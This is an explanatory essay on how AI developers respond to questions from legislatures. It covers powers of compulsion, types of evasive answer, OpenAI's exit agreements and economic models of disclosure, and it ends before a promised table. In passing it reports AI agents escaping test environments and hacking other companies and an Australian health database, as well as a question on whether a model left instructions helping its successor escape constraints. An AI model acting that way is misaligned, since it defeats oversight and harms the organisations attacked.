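# How AI companies answer questions from legislatures, and what their evasive answers show

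## What legislatures can ask AI companies and what they can compel

Legislatures question companies to write laws, to check how existing laws work and to find out why something went wrong. Since 2023, committees and individual members in Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have questioned the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) about their data, their safety work and the failures of their systems. Companies answered some questions fully. In other cases they refused, said the legislator's request was impossible, answered a different question or sent no one.

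A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Most frontier models grew out of large language models, which learn from "hundreds of billions or trillions of words", according to Ben Brooks of Stability AI in *Large language models* (2023), a transcript of evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee.

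A safety claim is a developer's statement about how dangerous a model is, how the developer tested it or how well its safeguards work. Many safety claims appear in a system card, which the developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and known risks. The developer decides which results go into the card, so a legislator who wants more than it contains usually has to ask. An answer is evasive if it leaves out what the legislator asked for, whatever the reason. The witness may be hiding something, may have signed a contract that forbids disclosure, or may not know.

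The US Supreme Court reasoned in 1927 that legislatures need the power to compel information because requests often fail and "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete". The Australian Senate quotes this passage in the guide to its own practice. A legislature's power to compel an answer depends on the form of the question and on the country.

### Four ways to put a question

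Most witnesses come because a committee invited them. Brooks appeared by invitation at the House of Lords session, alongside a government adviser, the incoming head of a research institute and a professor. The chair told the four that she did not want all of them to answer every question, "because otherwise we will be here for ever". A panel like this gives a committee a range of views in an afternoon, but it also lets a company's witness leave an awkward question to somebody else.

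Written questions can follow the hearing. In Australia, a witness who cannot or will not answer on the spot takes the question "on notice" and replies in writing; the closest US term is a question for the record. The Australian Senate's *Answers to Questions on Notice* lists sixteen such replies from hearings about AI on 20 and 21 May 2024, with the senator's name, the subject and the dates. The replies arrived 16 to 36 days after the questions. None came from a frontier developer, but the format would suit questions to one, because many questions about safety tests need figures that no executive knows from memory. However, the senator cannot interrupt a written reply, and the delay gives the company's lawyers time to narrow it.

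Members can also write to a company themselves. In August 2026, 51 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives signed two letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of the 23 questions to OpenAI was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints.

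The letter came from individual members of Congress, not from Congress itself as that headline says, so the companies had no legal duty to answer it or meet its deadline. The signatories also wanted the chief executives to testify under oath at hearings, which, according to Stanciuc, only House Speaker Mike Johnson could make happen. The signatories were not members of Johnson's party, which held the majority.

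The last form is an order, of varying force, to appear or hand over documents. Americans call it a subpoena, and the other English-speaking legislatures call it a summons.

### The US Congress

Congress has the strongest position of the four legislatures, partly because of its legal powers and partly because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the United States. Garvey (2021), a lawyer with Congress's research service, told a House subcommittee that subpoenas compel compliance, and cited a 1957 Supreme Court ruling that the power to investigate is broad and inherent in making law. A committee issues a subpoena by majority vote or through a chair to whom it has delegated the power, so the minority party cannot issue one alone.

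Congress can enforce a subpoena in three ways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*. Under inherent contempt, the House or the Senate detains and punishes the offender itself, a power that the Service's *Congressional Subpoenas* (2019) describes as "long-dormant". Under criminal contempt, the chamber refers the case to federal prosecutors, and a conviction carries between one and twelve months in jail. The chamber can also bring a civil suit for a court order. Criminal prosecution depends on a Justice Department that answers to the president, and a civil suit can take a long time.

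Committees may put witnesses under oath, and lying under oath is perjury. Even without an oath, section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code punishes a knowing and material false statement with up to five years in prison if it is made in an investigation or review that a committee has authorized. The section probably doesn't cover replies to letters that members send on their own account, such as those of August 2026, which the recipients also had no duty to answer. Congress can reach a foreign company that has US offices, but it has little power over a foreign executive who stays abroad.

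### The Australian Senate

The Australian Senate's formal power is at least as wide. Its paper *The Senate's Power to Obtain Evidence* says that the power has no known legal limit, but that no court has tested the question. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal briefing no. 109* explains that the Senate's standing orders give permanent committees the power to summon witnesses, while a select committee, which the Senate sets up for one subject, has that power only if the Senate grants it. The committee votes for the summons and its secretary signs it. If the witness ignores it, the committee reports this to the full Senate, which decides whether to punish the witness for contempt. The maximum penalty for a person is six months in prison or a fine of A$5,000. For a corporation it is a fine of A$25,000, which is tiny compared with a frontier developer's revenue.

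Summonses are rare, but a committee may need one to require an answer. According to the Australian Senate's guide, it would be unfair to force an answer from someone who came voluntarily. In 1971, when an invited witness declined to answer a question from a committee on the securities market, the committee summoned the witness and then required an answer. An executive who comes by invitation therefore breaks no rule by declining to answer, but senators can still summon the executive and require an answer.

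A witness may object to a question on any ground, and the committee must rule on the objection. The committee can offer to hear the answer in private, but this only partly addresses the usual worry about trade secrets, because the committee and the Senate can still publish private evidence later. Witnesses normally give evidence unsworn. An oath makes little legal difference, because a false or misleading answer can be a contempt with or without one.

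Foreigners can be summoned while they are in Australia, and so can companies there that have foreign parents. The guide advises against summoning anyone to give evidence from overseas, because Australian law cannot protect those witnesses from the law of the country they are in. In September 2026, after an OpenAI agent hacked a database of the Australian health system, a Senate inquiry called Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to appear, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Both men work in the United States, so by the guide's reasoning the inquiry could not fairly compel either of them until he was in Australia, whatever form the call took.

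### The UK House of Commons

A Commons select committee has the power to "send for persons, papers and records". In *Memorandum from Paul Evans, former Clerk of the Journals, House of Commons*, Evans recalled that he and his colleagues had to explain to MPs that these powers were almost unlimited in scope but largely unenforceable. The clerks discouraged committees from using them, for fear of destroying a "carefully cultivated illusion of omnipotence".

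A committee starts with informal requests, moves to a formal order and can then ask the whole House to order the witness to attend. If that fails, the House can find the witness in contempt and admonish them. It last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880, according to Kennon's *The DCMS Committee, Facebook and parliamentary powers and privilege*. In the House of Commons Committee of Privileges' *Select Committees and Contempts* (2019), John Benger, then Clerk of the House, said a summons means that if you do not turn up, "we will publish a criticism of you". He counted one summons from 1992 to 2007 and 11 or 12 in the years after, compared with roughly 3,000 witnesses in each parliamentary session.

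In 2018 and 2019 Dominic Cummings, who had directed the campaign to leave the EU, refused to appear before a committee and ignored an order of the House, which then admonished him. Less than four months later he was chief adviser to the prime minister (Jones and Ludlam, *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*). In 2022 the Committee of Privileges proposed making it a crime to defy a summons, but no government has taken up the proposal. At a House of Commons hearing, the committee called its plans "deliberately minimalist" and said it was not seeking a power to make witnesses answer questions once they had arrived.

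Committees rarely put witnesses under oath. In the view of the legal blog Head of Legal, lying to a committee is a contempt whether or not the witness is under oath, but the penalty is as weak as the one for failing to attend. Evans cites the inquiry into phone hacking at News International. The House later found that two witnesses had lied to a committee, and it admonished them.

Committees can also summon foreign nationals only while they are in the country, Damian Collins told MPs in Hansard's *Privileges Debate* (2019). The committee he chaired had wanted to question Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook but could only invite him. Kraft's chief executive declined to appear in 2011 and, Kennon supposes, then stayed away from Britain. Rupert Murdoch appeared that same year, and Kennon guesses that he did so because he had businesses in Britain. Google DeepMind is the exception among frontier developers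 because its headquarters are in London.

Companies therefore attend mostly to protect their standing with the public and the government. Jones and Ludlam advise lawyers to ask what serves a client's wider interests, which is usually cooperation, rather than whether the client must attend. Attendance does not guarantee useful answers. In January 2025 a representative of the clothing retailer Shein attended a hearing on labour rights and answered so little that the chair said it had "bordered on contempt".

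### The European Parliament

The European Parliament has the weakest powers to obtain answers from AI companies. Its ordinary committees can only invite companies to hearings. It can also set up a temporary committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members ask for one, under rules in the European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Corrigendum to the Decision of the European Parliament* (1995). Such a committee investigates breaches of EU law and maladministration by EU institutions, national authorities and others whom EU law empowers to implement it. This remit does not cover a private developer's conduct as such. The committee may "request any other person to give evidence", but the rules set no penalty for a private person who refuses or answers falsely, wherever that person lives. The Parliament's President formally makes the request, under the European Parliament's *Rule 215*.

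Special committees, which the Parliament has used more often, have no formal powers, as its research service notes in EPRS (2016). The Parliament had been trying to strengthen its powers of inquiry since 2012, but when *The European Parliament's investigative powers* (2021) was published, it had still not won the consent of the Commission or the Council of member governments. The European Commission's AI Office, not the Parliament, has the legal power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models.

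### Types of answer

*How Not to Answer Questions in Political Interviews*, a 1993 paper by the psychologists Peter Bull and Kate Mayer, gave researchers usable terms for evasion. Bull and Mayer sorted every non-reply in eight televised interviews with Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock from the 1987 British election campaign into eleven categories. These included ignoring the question, attacking it, declining to answer, giving a partial answer and claiming to have answered already.

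Several of these carry over to company witnesses, who decline to answer, give half answers and say that the answer is already public. Attacking the questioner is less useful to a witness whose industry the committee may regulate. A company can also reply in writing weeks later or stay away, which can't happen in a recorded interview. The types below allow for these differences. The examples are invented, and all respond to the question "How many safety tests did your newest model fail before release, and which ones?"

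| Type | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Full answer | "Three: two on hacking and one on biology. Here are their names." |
| Partial answer | "It failed three." |
| Refusal | "We don't disclose that, for security reasons." |
| Deferral | "I'll take that on notice." |
| Infeasibility claim | "Nobody can give you a number, because these tests have no pass mark." |
| Reframing | "We take testing very seriously. Our testing team has doubled in size." |
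| Pointing to a published document | "Our system card describes our testing." |
| Non-attendance | The company sends its regrets, and the senator never gets to ask. |

Some of these labels are provisional. A deferral needs a new label once the written reply arrives or fails to arrive. Pointing to a system card is a full answer if the card names the failed tests and evasive otherwise, so labeling it requires reading the card. A claim of infeasibility may be true. A single reply can also mix types, as when a witness gives the number, refuses to give the names and then cites the size of the team.

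### Recording an exchange

Comparing exchanges between legislatures and companies requires five facts about each one: the question, the reply, what the reply left out, the company's stated reason for leaving it out, and whether later evidence showed that the information existed. The wording of the question matters because a company has an excuse for a vague reply if the question was vague. The stated reason matters because finding the information in the company's files would show that "we don't know" was false, but would not contradict "we won't say".

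The fifth fact is the hardest to get and often the most useful. If the invented witness had said that the company kept no list of failed tests, and a court case later produced the list with a date before the hearing, the reply would look quite different. Often no such evidence emerges, and the right entry is then "unknown", because a lack of later evidence does not show that the company had nothing.

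Well-known exchanges between legislators and developers are an unrepresentative sample of what companies say to legislatures. Reporters write up the clashes, and Jones and Ludlam observe that successful appearances often go unreported. The most prominent companies also get the most questions, which gives them more chances to evade. A collection of notable exchanges can therefore show which kinds of evasive answer occur and in what circumstances, but not how often developers evade or whether one does it more than another. Measuring that would require coding every question in a defined set of hearings, as Bull and Mayer did for interviews with Thatcher and Kinnock. They found that each had replied to fewer than two questions in five.

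## Three explanations of an evasive answer

Critics say AI companies withhold facts they could disclose, because disclosure would reduce their sales, bring lawsuits or invite regulation. The companies say some facts have to stay confidential. Many researchers say that often nobody knows the answer, and that nobody could check a full answer if a company gave one. On that view, legislators would gain more from better measurement and outside testing than from harder questions. More than one of these explanations may apply to a single reply.

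Much of the public argument comes from one hearing. On 17 September 2024, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from four people who had worked inside technology companies or helped to oversee one. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within days. William Saunders researched how to control AI systems at OpenAI for three years and resigned in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell started Google's Ethical AI team and now works at Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models for download. David Evan Harris worked on responsible AI at Meta.

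Legislators value such witnesses because they may know what a company's official witness left out. The four testified under oath, but they were not neutral. Toner had clashed with Altman, Saunders had "lost faith" in OpenAI, and Mitchell worked for a company whose business depends on openness. A House of Commons committee also heard former employees in October 2026.

### Companies withhold what would cost them

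Toner (2024) argued in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that competition for money and staff leads some AI companies to let the launch date determine how much safety work they do. In her account, developers need billions of dollars for chips and data centers, and investors and skilled staff want to join the company that is ahead. She wrote that her time on the board taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

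Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, asked what she had in mind, and she gave two examples, recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases, but Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without its approval. OpenAI later launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it, and people inside OpenAI worried that the company had not fully kept its safety commitments. Both examples concern what companies did, not what they told legislators, but a company that has cut a safety process short has a reason to describe that process only in general terms.

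In an open letter of June 2024, current and former employees of frontier developers wrote that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the risks are. They did not trust all of the companies to share this information voluntarily. Saunders (2024) attached the letter to *Written Testimony of William Saunders*.

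Altman had told the same subcommittee in 2023 that before any release OpenAI "conducts extensive testing, engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits". Senator Josh Hawley read this out and asked Toner, a prominent critic of Altman, whether it was accurate. She replied that the company's activities could accurately be described that way, and that the question was "how much is enough?" She wanted to know, for example, whether a safety team helps to plan a product from the start or receives it two weeks before the launch. Toner accepted that Altman's statement was true, but it left out what a senator would need to judge whether the testing was adequate.

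Mitchell described other ways to give a true but uninformative answer. In *Written Testimony for the U.S. Senate Subcommittee*, Mitchell (2024) wrote that companies say they are open about their "training data" when they mean only the fine-tuning data, which adapts a finished model to a task, and not the far larger body of data used to build the model. Regulators who ask to see the data can also get drawn into discussing the harm of publishing all of it, although the company could show it to a few trusted people under a nondisclosure agreement. At the hearing, she added that companies keep responsible-AI teams partly "so that they can tell senators that they have them", and then usually leave those teams out of critical decisions.

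Companies may also benefit when legislators do not ask a question at all. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 and found that senators often repeated the industry's hopes without its qualifications. For example, Altman said AI might one day help to cure cancer but current systems could not, and at a later hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach also argues that senators adopted the industry's view that AI is unstoppable, and therefore dismissed a pause in development with few questions. However, she set out to look for industry influence and illustrates it with selected passages. She does not count evasive answers or compare companies' witnesses with others.

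### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best documentary evidence that a developer suppressed criticism for its own benefit is OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. Saunders told the senators that OpenAI gave it to every departing employee. Those who refused to sign would lose all their equity. Those who signed could not criticize OpenAI or tell anyone that they had signed. The ban lasted for life, according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

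Nondisclosure agreements protect particular information, and many technology companies use them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism, even when it rests on public facts. The need to protect trade secrets cannot justify forbidding such criticism or hiding the agreements themselves.

After Vox published the story in May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, which is equity an employee has already earned. He said he had not known about the provision and should have. Gizmodo then reported that he and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apparently signed some of the documents that contained it. The signatures weaken Altman's account but do not refute it, because people sign company documents without reading them. About a week after the first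 story, OpenAI released most former employees from the nondisparagement clause, keeping it only where it was mutual, and Kwon apologized.

In July anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. Their lawyers set out four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). They alleged, among other things, that the company required employees to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the payments that US law offers to whistleblowers. If employees did need consent, that matters a good deal to legislators, who often depend on employees to learn that a company's answer was incomplete.

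Five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to OpenAI on 22 July. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024), they asked it to stop enforcing the non-disparagement agreements and to remove "any other provisions" that it could use to punish employees who raise concerns. Their letter gave the example of barring someone from a tender offer, a private event at which employees can sell their shares. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reports that OpenAI pledged not to enforce the agreements, with some exceptions. On the other provisions, OpenAI replied that it had never canceled vested equity and would not do so. That did not answer the question, because an employee who keeps shares but cannot sell them is still punished for speaking out.

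On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley sent Altman three more questions to answer by 15 August. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and requested copies of the new agreements. He asked how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had let them. He also asked for the number of SEC investigations into the company and the basis and outcome of each. A company would normally have the documents and numbers needed to answer these questions, so not knowing would have been a poor excuse.

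OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company's policy protects employees' right to raise issues with any government agency and that it had voided the clauses in May. But Grassley's spokesperson said in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) that his staff had asked for records twice in July and OpenAI had not yet provided them. The deadline was still two weeks away, so OpenAI had delayed but not yet refused. Grassley was in the minority on his committee, so he could not issue a subpoena by himself.

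The dispute is good evidence that OpenAI discouraged criticism for reasons that had little to do with legitimate secrets, and that it changed course quickly once the press found out. It is weaker evidence about what the company tells legislatures, because the agreements bound former employees and did not govern what executives said at hearings. OpenAI also says it never used its power to cancel equity.

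### Some information should stay secret

OpenAI gave two common reasons for secrecy in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It withheld the model's size, hardware, training data make-up and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The first reason is commercial. A training method is worth money because rivals lack it, and a public answer would give it to all of them. Even the employees who signed the open letter accepted that staff who speak out should protect trade secrets. But the commercial reason is stronger for withholding the method than the results, because a rival would learn much less from the number of safety tests a model failed than from a description of how the developer trained it.

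Theft is a more serious worry. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Saunders said OpenAI had long periods when vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. A company would be foolish to describe such a vulnerability in public before fixing it. But Saunders raised the matter because OpenAI claimed to take security seriously and, in his view, did not make it a priority. A committee could reasonably ask whether the company knew of serious vulnerabilities and how long they lasted, without asking how to exploit them.

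Some safety information would directly help attackers. According to Saunders, people can "jailbreak" every current AI system, meaning they can talk it into giving help that its developer tried to block. A public list of working jailbreaks would show attackers how to do this. Mitchell, who had come to argue for more transparency, withheld information for the same reason. When Blumenthal asked how companies could keep child abuse images out of their training data, she said there were ways to tell whether a dataset might have a problem. She would not describe them "because of potential malicious actors watching", but offered to follow up with him privately.

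Privacy can justify keeping conversations and training data from the public. OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* gives the example of research into how AI platforms affect mental health. Researchers would have to combine data about the platform with data about its users' health, and nobody can safely publish either. Deleting personal details first would be unreliable. Mitchell explained that software finds email addresses easily but confuses phone and social security numbers with page numbers, dates and mathematics. But privacy is a poor reason to withhold a total, such as the number of times a safeguard failed.

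Lawyers give companies two further reasons for caution. Several developers are defending copyright suits over their training data, and the plaintiffs can quote an executive's testimony in court. US securities law also limits what a company may say publicly around the time of a share offering, because publicity can raise demand before investors have read the official prospectus. The same law exposes the company to claims over false statements. These securities rules do not excuse a company from a subpoena, and they generally let it keep releasing ordinary factual information about its business. Both reasons weaken with time, so a committee can ask when the lawsuit or offering is likely to end and repeat its question then.

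To their credit, the companies have also published information that no law required. Mitchell and her colleagues at Google devised the model card, which describes a model's intended uses and compares its performance for different groups of people. Other companies adopted the idea, and frontier developers were publishing system cards before they were legally required to. Some included unfavorable findings. When OpenAI released o1, its system card reported that the model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. Saunders, who had left the company seven months earlier, warned of this risk at the hearing a few days later.

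That disclosure shows the company does not hide everything unflattering, but it could still be withholding worse news. Toner remarked that when OpenAI has safety processes, it announces them "loudly and proudly".

Most of these grounds justify limiting who sees the information rather than withholding it from everyone. Toner called outside auditors a middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency, because a company can show confidential information to a few vetted people. Mitchell suggested that government employees could examine a company's work under a nondisclosure agreement. A company that cites confidentiality but also refuses such arrangements should give the legislature a further reason.

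### Often nobody knows

Toner's testimony also supports a more charitable reading of vague answers. She called the science of measuring AI progress and risk "extremely immature". In 2024 there was no agreed method for comparing models' capabilities or assessing their risks, and experts had no neutral way to settle their disagreements. So when a senator asks an executive how likely a model is to cause a disaster, the executive has no established figure to give.

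Mitchell compared building a model to baking a cake. A baker knows roughly what adding more egg will do, but developers have no comparable understanding of how their training data affect a model's behavior. Researchers can gain some of that understanding from ablation studies, in which they change one input and measure the effect. She said researchers had almost forgotten this practice in their pursuit of ever more data.

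The tests that developers do run can miss dangerous capabilities. Saunders saw a real risk that OpenAI would miss them in future systems. He also said that nobody knows how to ensure the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A company that reports finding no dangerous capability may be describing its tests fully and honestly and still be wrong about the model.

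The critics could not answer every question either. Hawley asked Toner whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public. She said it depended "entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". She had no product to defend and had just criticized the company under oath, so she probably gave a conditional answer because the facts did not support a firmer one. The same answer from an executive might well have sounded evasive.

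People who explain evasive answers in this way want money and legal authority for measurement and independent tests. Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models before and after release. Mitchell thought this could help hold companies "accountable for the statements they make". Toner also welcomed it, but said its value would depend on what the testers could access and when. She thought it reasonable for much of the testing to happen in private, which would make it hard for outsiders to judge.

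Companies now ask for outside tests themselves. In September 2026, after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, OpenAI urged Congress to require testing standards and independent assessments, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Legislators should see the text of a bill before taking much comfort from this. Harris told the subcommittee that technology lobbyists in California had asked legislators to replace "shall" with "may" in bills, which makes a requirement optional.

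The main objection to this explanation is that a company can choose not to find out. Mitchell said she had worked on methods for finding problematic content in training data, but her efforts fell "on deaf ears". She and Harris explained that companies tend to promote people for launching products, and that nobody can prove careful work prevented a scandal. Mitchell also thought that companies exaggerate when they say they cannot predict what a model will do. For example, a model trained on pictures of children can probably generate pictures of children.

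But developers sometimes have a better excuse for not knowing. Mitchell believed that a developer might break several laws by searching its data for child abuse images.

Toner objected that companies also use this explanation against regulation, telling legislators that the science is too young while they spend billions of dollars building more powerful systems. If nobody can measure the risks, that is at least as good a reason to slow development or let outsiders examine the systems as it is to delay regulation.

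### Where the explanations part

Five questions help to distinguish the explanations, though some of them have little to say about one or another.

| Question | Favors self-interest | Favors justified secrecy | Favors ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company have the information? | Its records contain the fact and predate the answer, in which it claimed not to know. | It had the fact, said so and gave its reason for withholding it. | A thorough search of its records finds nothing. |
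| Was the claimed impossibility real? | The company or a rival had already done what it called impossible. | A law or contract really did forbid it. | Independent experts with full access cannot do it either. |
| Was the secrecy needed? | Disclosure would only embarrass the company, or it refuses even a private answer. | It tells vetted outsiders, and they agree that publication would do harm. | Little bearing, because the company has no fact to hide. |
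| Do answers improve when the facts are known independently? | The company quickly confirms what it had known all along. | It confirms what is already public and still protects the sensitive details. | It learns the facts from the outside work. |
| Could a full answer be checked? | Yes, but the company resists the check. | Yes, by a few people in private. | No, because experts with the same data still disagree. |

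A legislator has to ask these questions about each missing fact separately. In September 2026, US Representative Casar complained to OpenAI that it had left much of his letter about the break-ins unanswered (Casar 2026). The letter asked for the task prompt, the written instructions that OpenAI gave its models. OpenAI presumably had the prompt, which outside investigators had described, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why it was missing. The letter also asked whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorized action that the models took. OpenAI may well not have known, and it might have had no way to prove that its list was complete.

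A company may have no records on a question because it chose not to investigate. If its managers turned down a test that staff proposed, "we don't know" is true, but self-interest may still be the reason. The refused proposal, the budget for such work and the practice of rival companies would help to show whether the company could easily have found out.

The need for secrecy is easier to test, because a committee can offer to hear the answer with fewer people present or in less detail. Mitchell proposed a private conversation before anyone asked her to. A company may still have a good reason to refuse a committee's offer, since committees can sometimes publish private evidence later, but it should then be able to suggest a safer arrangement.

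If a company's answer improves after the facts come out, it matters when the company learned them. OpenAI wrote its own exit agreements, so it knew their terms before the press reported them, although Altman says he was unaware of the equity clause. The break-ins are harder to judge. Casar wrote that outside reports showed a far larger attack than OpenAI's first disclosures had suggested. If OpenAI was still working out the scale when it made those disclosures, they were incomplete but not necessarily evasive.

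Whether anyone can check an answer depends partly on how specific it is. An auditor with access to the logs can check how many safety tests a model failed, but nobody can check a statement that the model is safe without some agreement about which tests a safe model has to pass.

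## What can be inferred when a company does not answer

When a developer refuses to say how many safety tests its model failed, a legislator still learns something, because a developer with good results has a reason to publish them. Economists showed around 1980 that, under ideal conditions, an audience can infer nearly everything from this kind of silence. Hearings fall well short of those conditions, so how much a legislator can infer from a refusal depends on how likely a company with nothing to hide would be to refuse too.

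### Why silence should mark the worst

Suppose five developers have models that failed zero, one, two, three and four safety tests. Each can publish its number for free, and none can lie, because anyone can check. The public knows the five numbers but not which belongs to whom. If all five stay silent, the public assumes each failed the average of two tests. The developer with no failures therefore gains by publishing. The average among the other four is now two and a half, so the developer with one failure gains by publishing too. The average then rises to three, so the developer with two failures publishes, followed by the one with three. The last developer has nothing to gain from publishing, but everyone can now work out its number. Economists call this unravelling.

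Silence can be informative even when a company has no competitors. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a single seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said there were at least three. If the seller says "at least six", the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers offer the price of the worst box that fits the seller's words, so the seller does best by giving the exact number. By the same reasoning, a developer that reports "fewer than ten" failed tests has failed nine.

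Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a game in which a salesman may hide any of his data from a buyer but may not misreport it. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out, and the salesman's best response is to leave nothing out. Milgrom suggested that such games could also describe a regulated firm and its regulator.

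Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few of the salesman's data points. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. A senator with five minutes for questions is in much the same position. If a witness has fifty test results and time to describe five, the senator will hear the best five, so she can learn more by naming the five tests herself.

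According to the unravelling argument, a self-interested company should disclose every fact except the worst, because people would otherwise assume the worst. If such companies stay silent anyway, one of the conditions for unravelling must be missing. This makes it hard for critics to explain evasive answers by self-interest alone.

A company's silence is often hard to interpret because people could not have checked its answer. Grossman gives the example of a doctor, who can state his class rank in medical school but gains nothing by calling himself "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody can say what "best" means. The claim "our model is safe" is hard to check for the same reason. Grossman showed that a warranty can sometimes replace a checkable statement. Buyers cannot easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can promise to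 pay if it does. Buyers will then be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. A developer could likewise accept liability for specified harms, although the promise would be worth little if the damage exceeded the company's assets.

The buyer in Milgrom's model can also tell when the salesman is withholding information, which a committee often can't do with a company. For the model to apply, silence must also hurt the company. Buyers pay less for an unlabeled box of apples, but a committee that suspects the worst may not have the votes to act on its suspicion.

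### When an innocent company stays silent

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops partway if disclosure is costly. Suppose that if the public knew a company's safety record, it would value the company at between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Suppose also that disclosure costs the company 30, perhaps because rivals learn how it runs its tests. Companies worth less than 60 then stay silent, and the public values each of them at their average, which is 30. A company worth 55 stays silent because disclosing its record would leave it with only 25. A company worth 80 discloses and is left with 50. At exactly 60, disclosure and silence both leave a company with 30.

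If disclosure costs 10, the line falls to 20, and only poor records stay hidden. If it costs 50 or more, nobody discloses anything, and nothing can be inferred from silence. In *Discretionary Disclosure*, Richarson (2001) summarizes the general result that the higher the fixed cost, the better the news has to be before a firm discloses it. He adds that Verrecchia later found that more precise information lowers the line, because withholding it harms the firm more. Better safety tests might therefore lead companies to disclose more, as well as producing better facts.

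In the economic case for justified secrecy, a company with a respectable record may stay silent because the answer would give away something valuable. In this model, answering costs the company the same whether the news is good or bad. Revealing a training method fits, since rivals could copy it from a safe developer as easily as from a reckless one. Fines and lost customers do not fit, because they follow only from bad news. A company that stays silent to avoid them is hiding a bad fact, even if its lawyers call the risk a "cost of disclosure".

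Unravelling also stops if the company may not know the answer. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has no forecast or is hiding a bad one.

Suppose, on the same 0-to-100 scale, that disclosure is free but only 75% of companies know their own value, and the others cannot prove that they don't. Companies that know they are worth less than about 33 then stay silent. They make up half of the silent group, and the other half are companies that do not know their value. The public values the whole group at 33, so a company worth 5 benefits from staying silent. If 96% of companies know their value, the threshold falls to about 17, and only a fifth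 of the silent companies do not know their value.

Dye's explanation corresponds to the view that often nobody knows the answer. It also shows how that view can help a company with something to hide, since feigning ignorance is safer when real ignorance is common. A committee can reduce this protection by asking whether the company ran a given test before asking for the result. A company that ran the test can then no longer plead ignorance. Dye's model explains little about companies that choose not to test, because it assumes that ignorance is a matter of chance. Companies have less reason to test if legislators readily excuse ignorance.

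### How much a refusal should change a legislator's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, turns this reasoning into numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the hidden fact is bad, as the legislator judged it before asking. Let *a* be the chance that a company with a bad fact stays silent, and *b* the chance that a company with a good fact does. Then:

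chance that the fact is bad, given silence = (*p* × *a*) / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Suppose that 20 of 100 companies would have to reveal something bad if they answered a legislator's question. If 90% of those 20 stay silent (18 companies), and so do 60% of the other 80 (48 companies), then 18 of the 66 silent companies have something bad to reveal. A company's silence therefore raises the legislator's estimate that it is one of the 20 only from 20% to about 27%. If only 10% of the other 80 stay silent (8 companies), the share is 18 of 26, and the estimate rises to about 69%.

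The guilty companies behaved the same way in both cases, so a refusal is most informative where an innocent company would have answered. Legislators who ask only whether a guilty company would refuse will nearly always conclude that it would, and will learn little.

The starting estimate matters too. This table keeps the assumption that 90% of companies with a bad fact stay silent.

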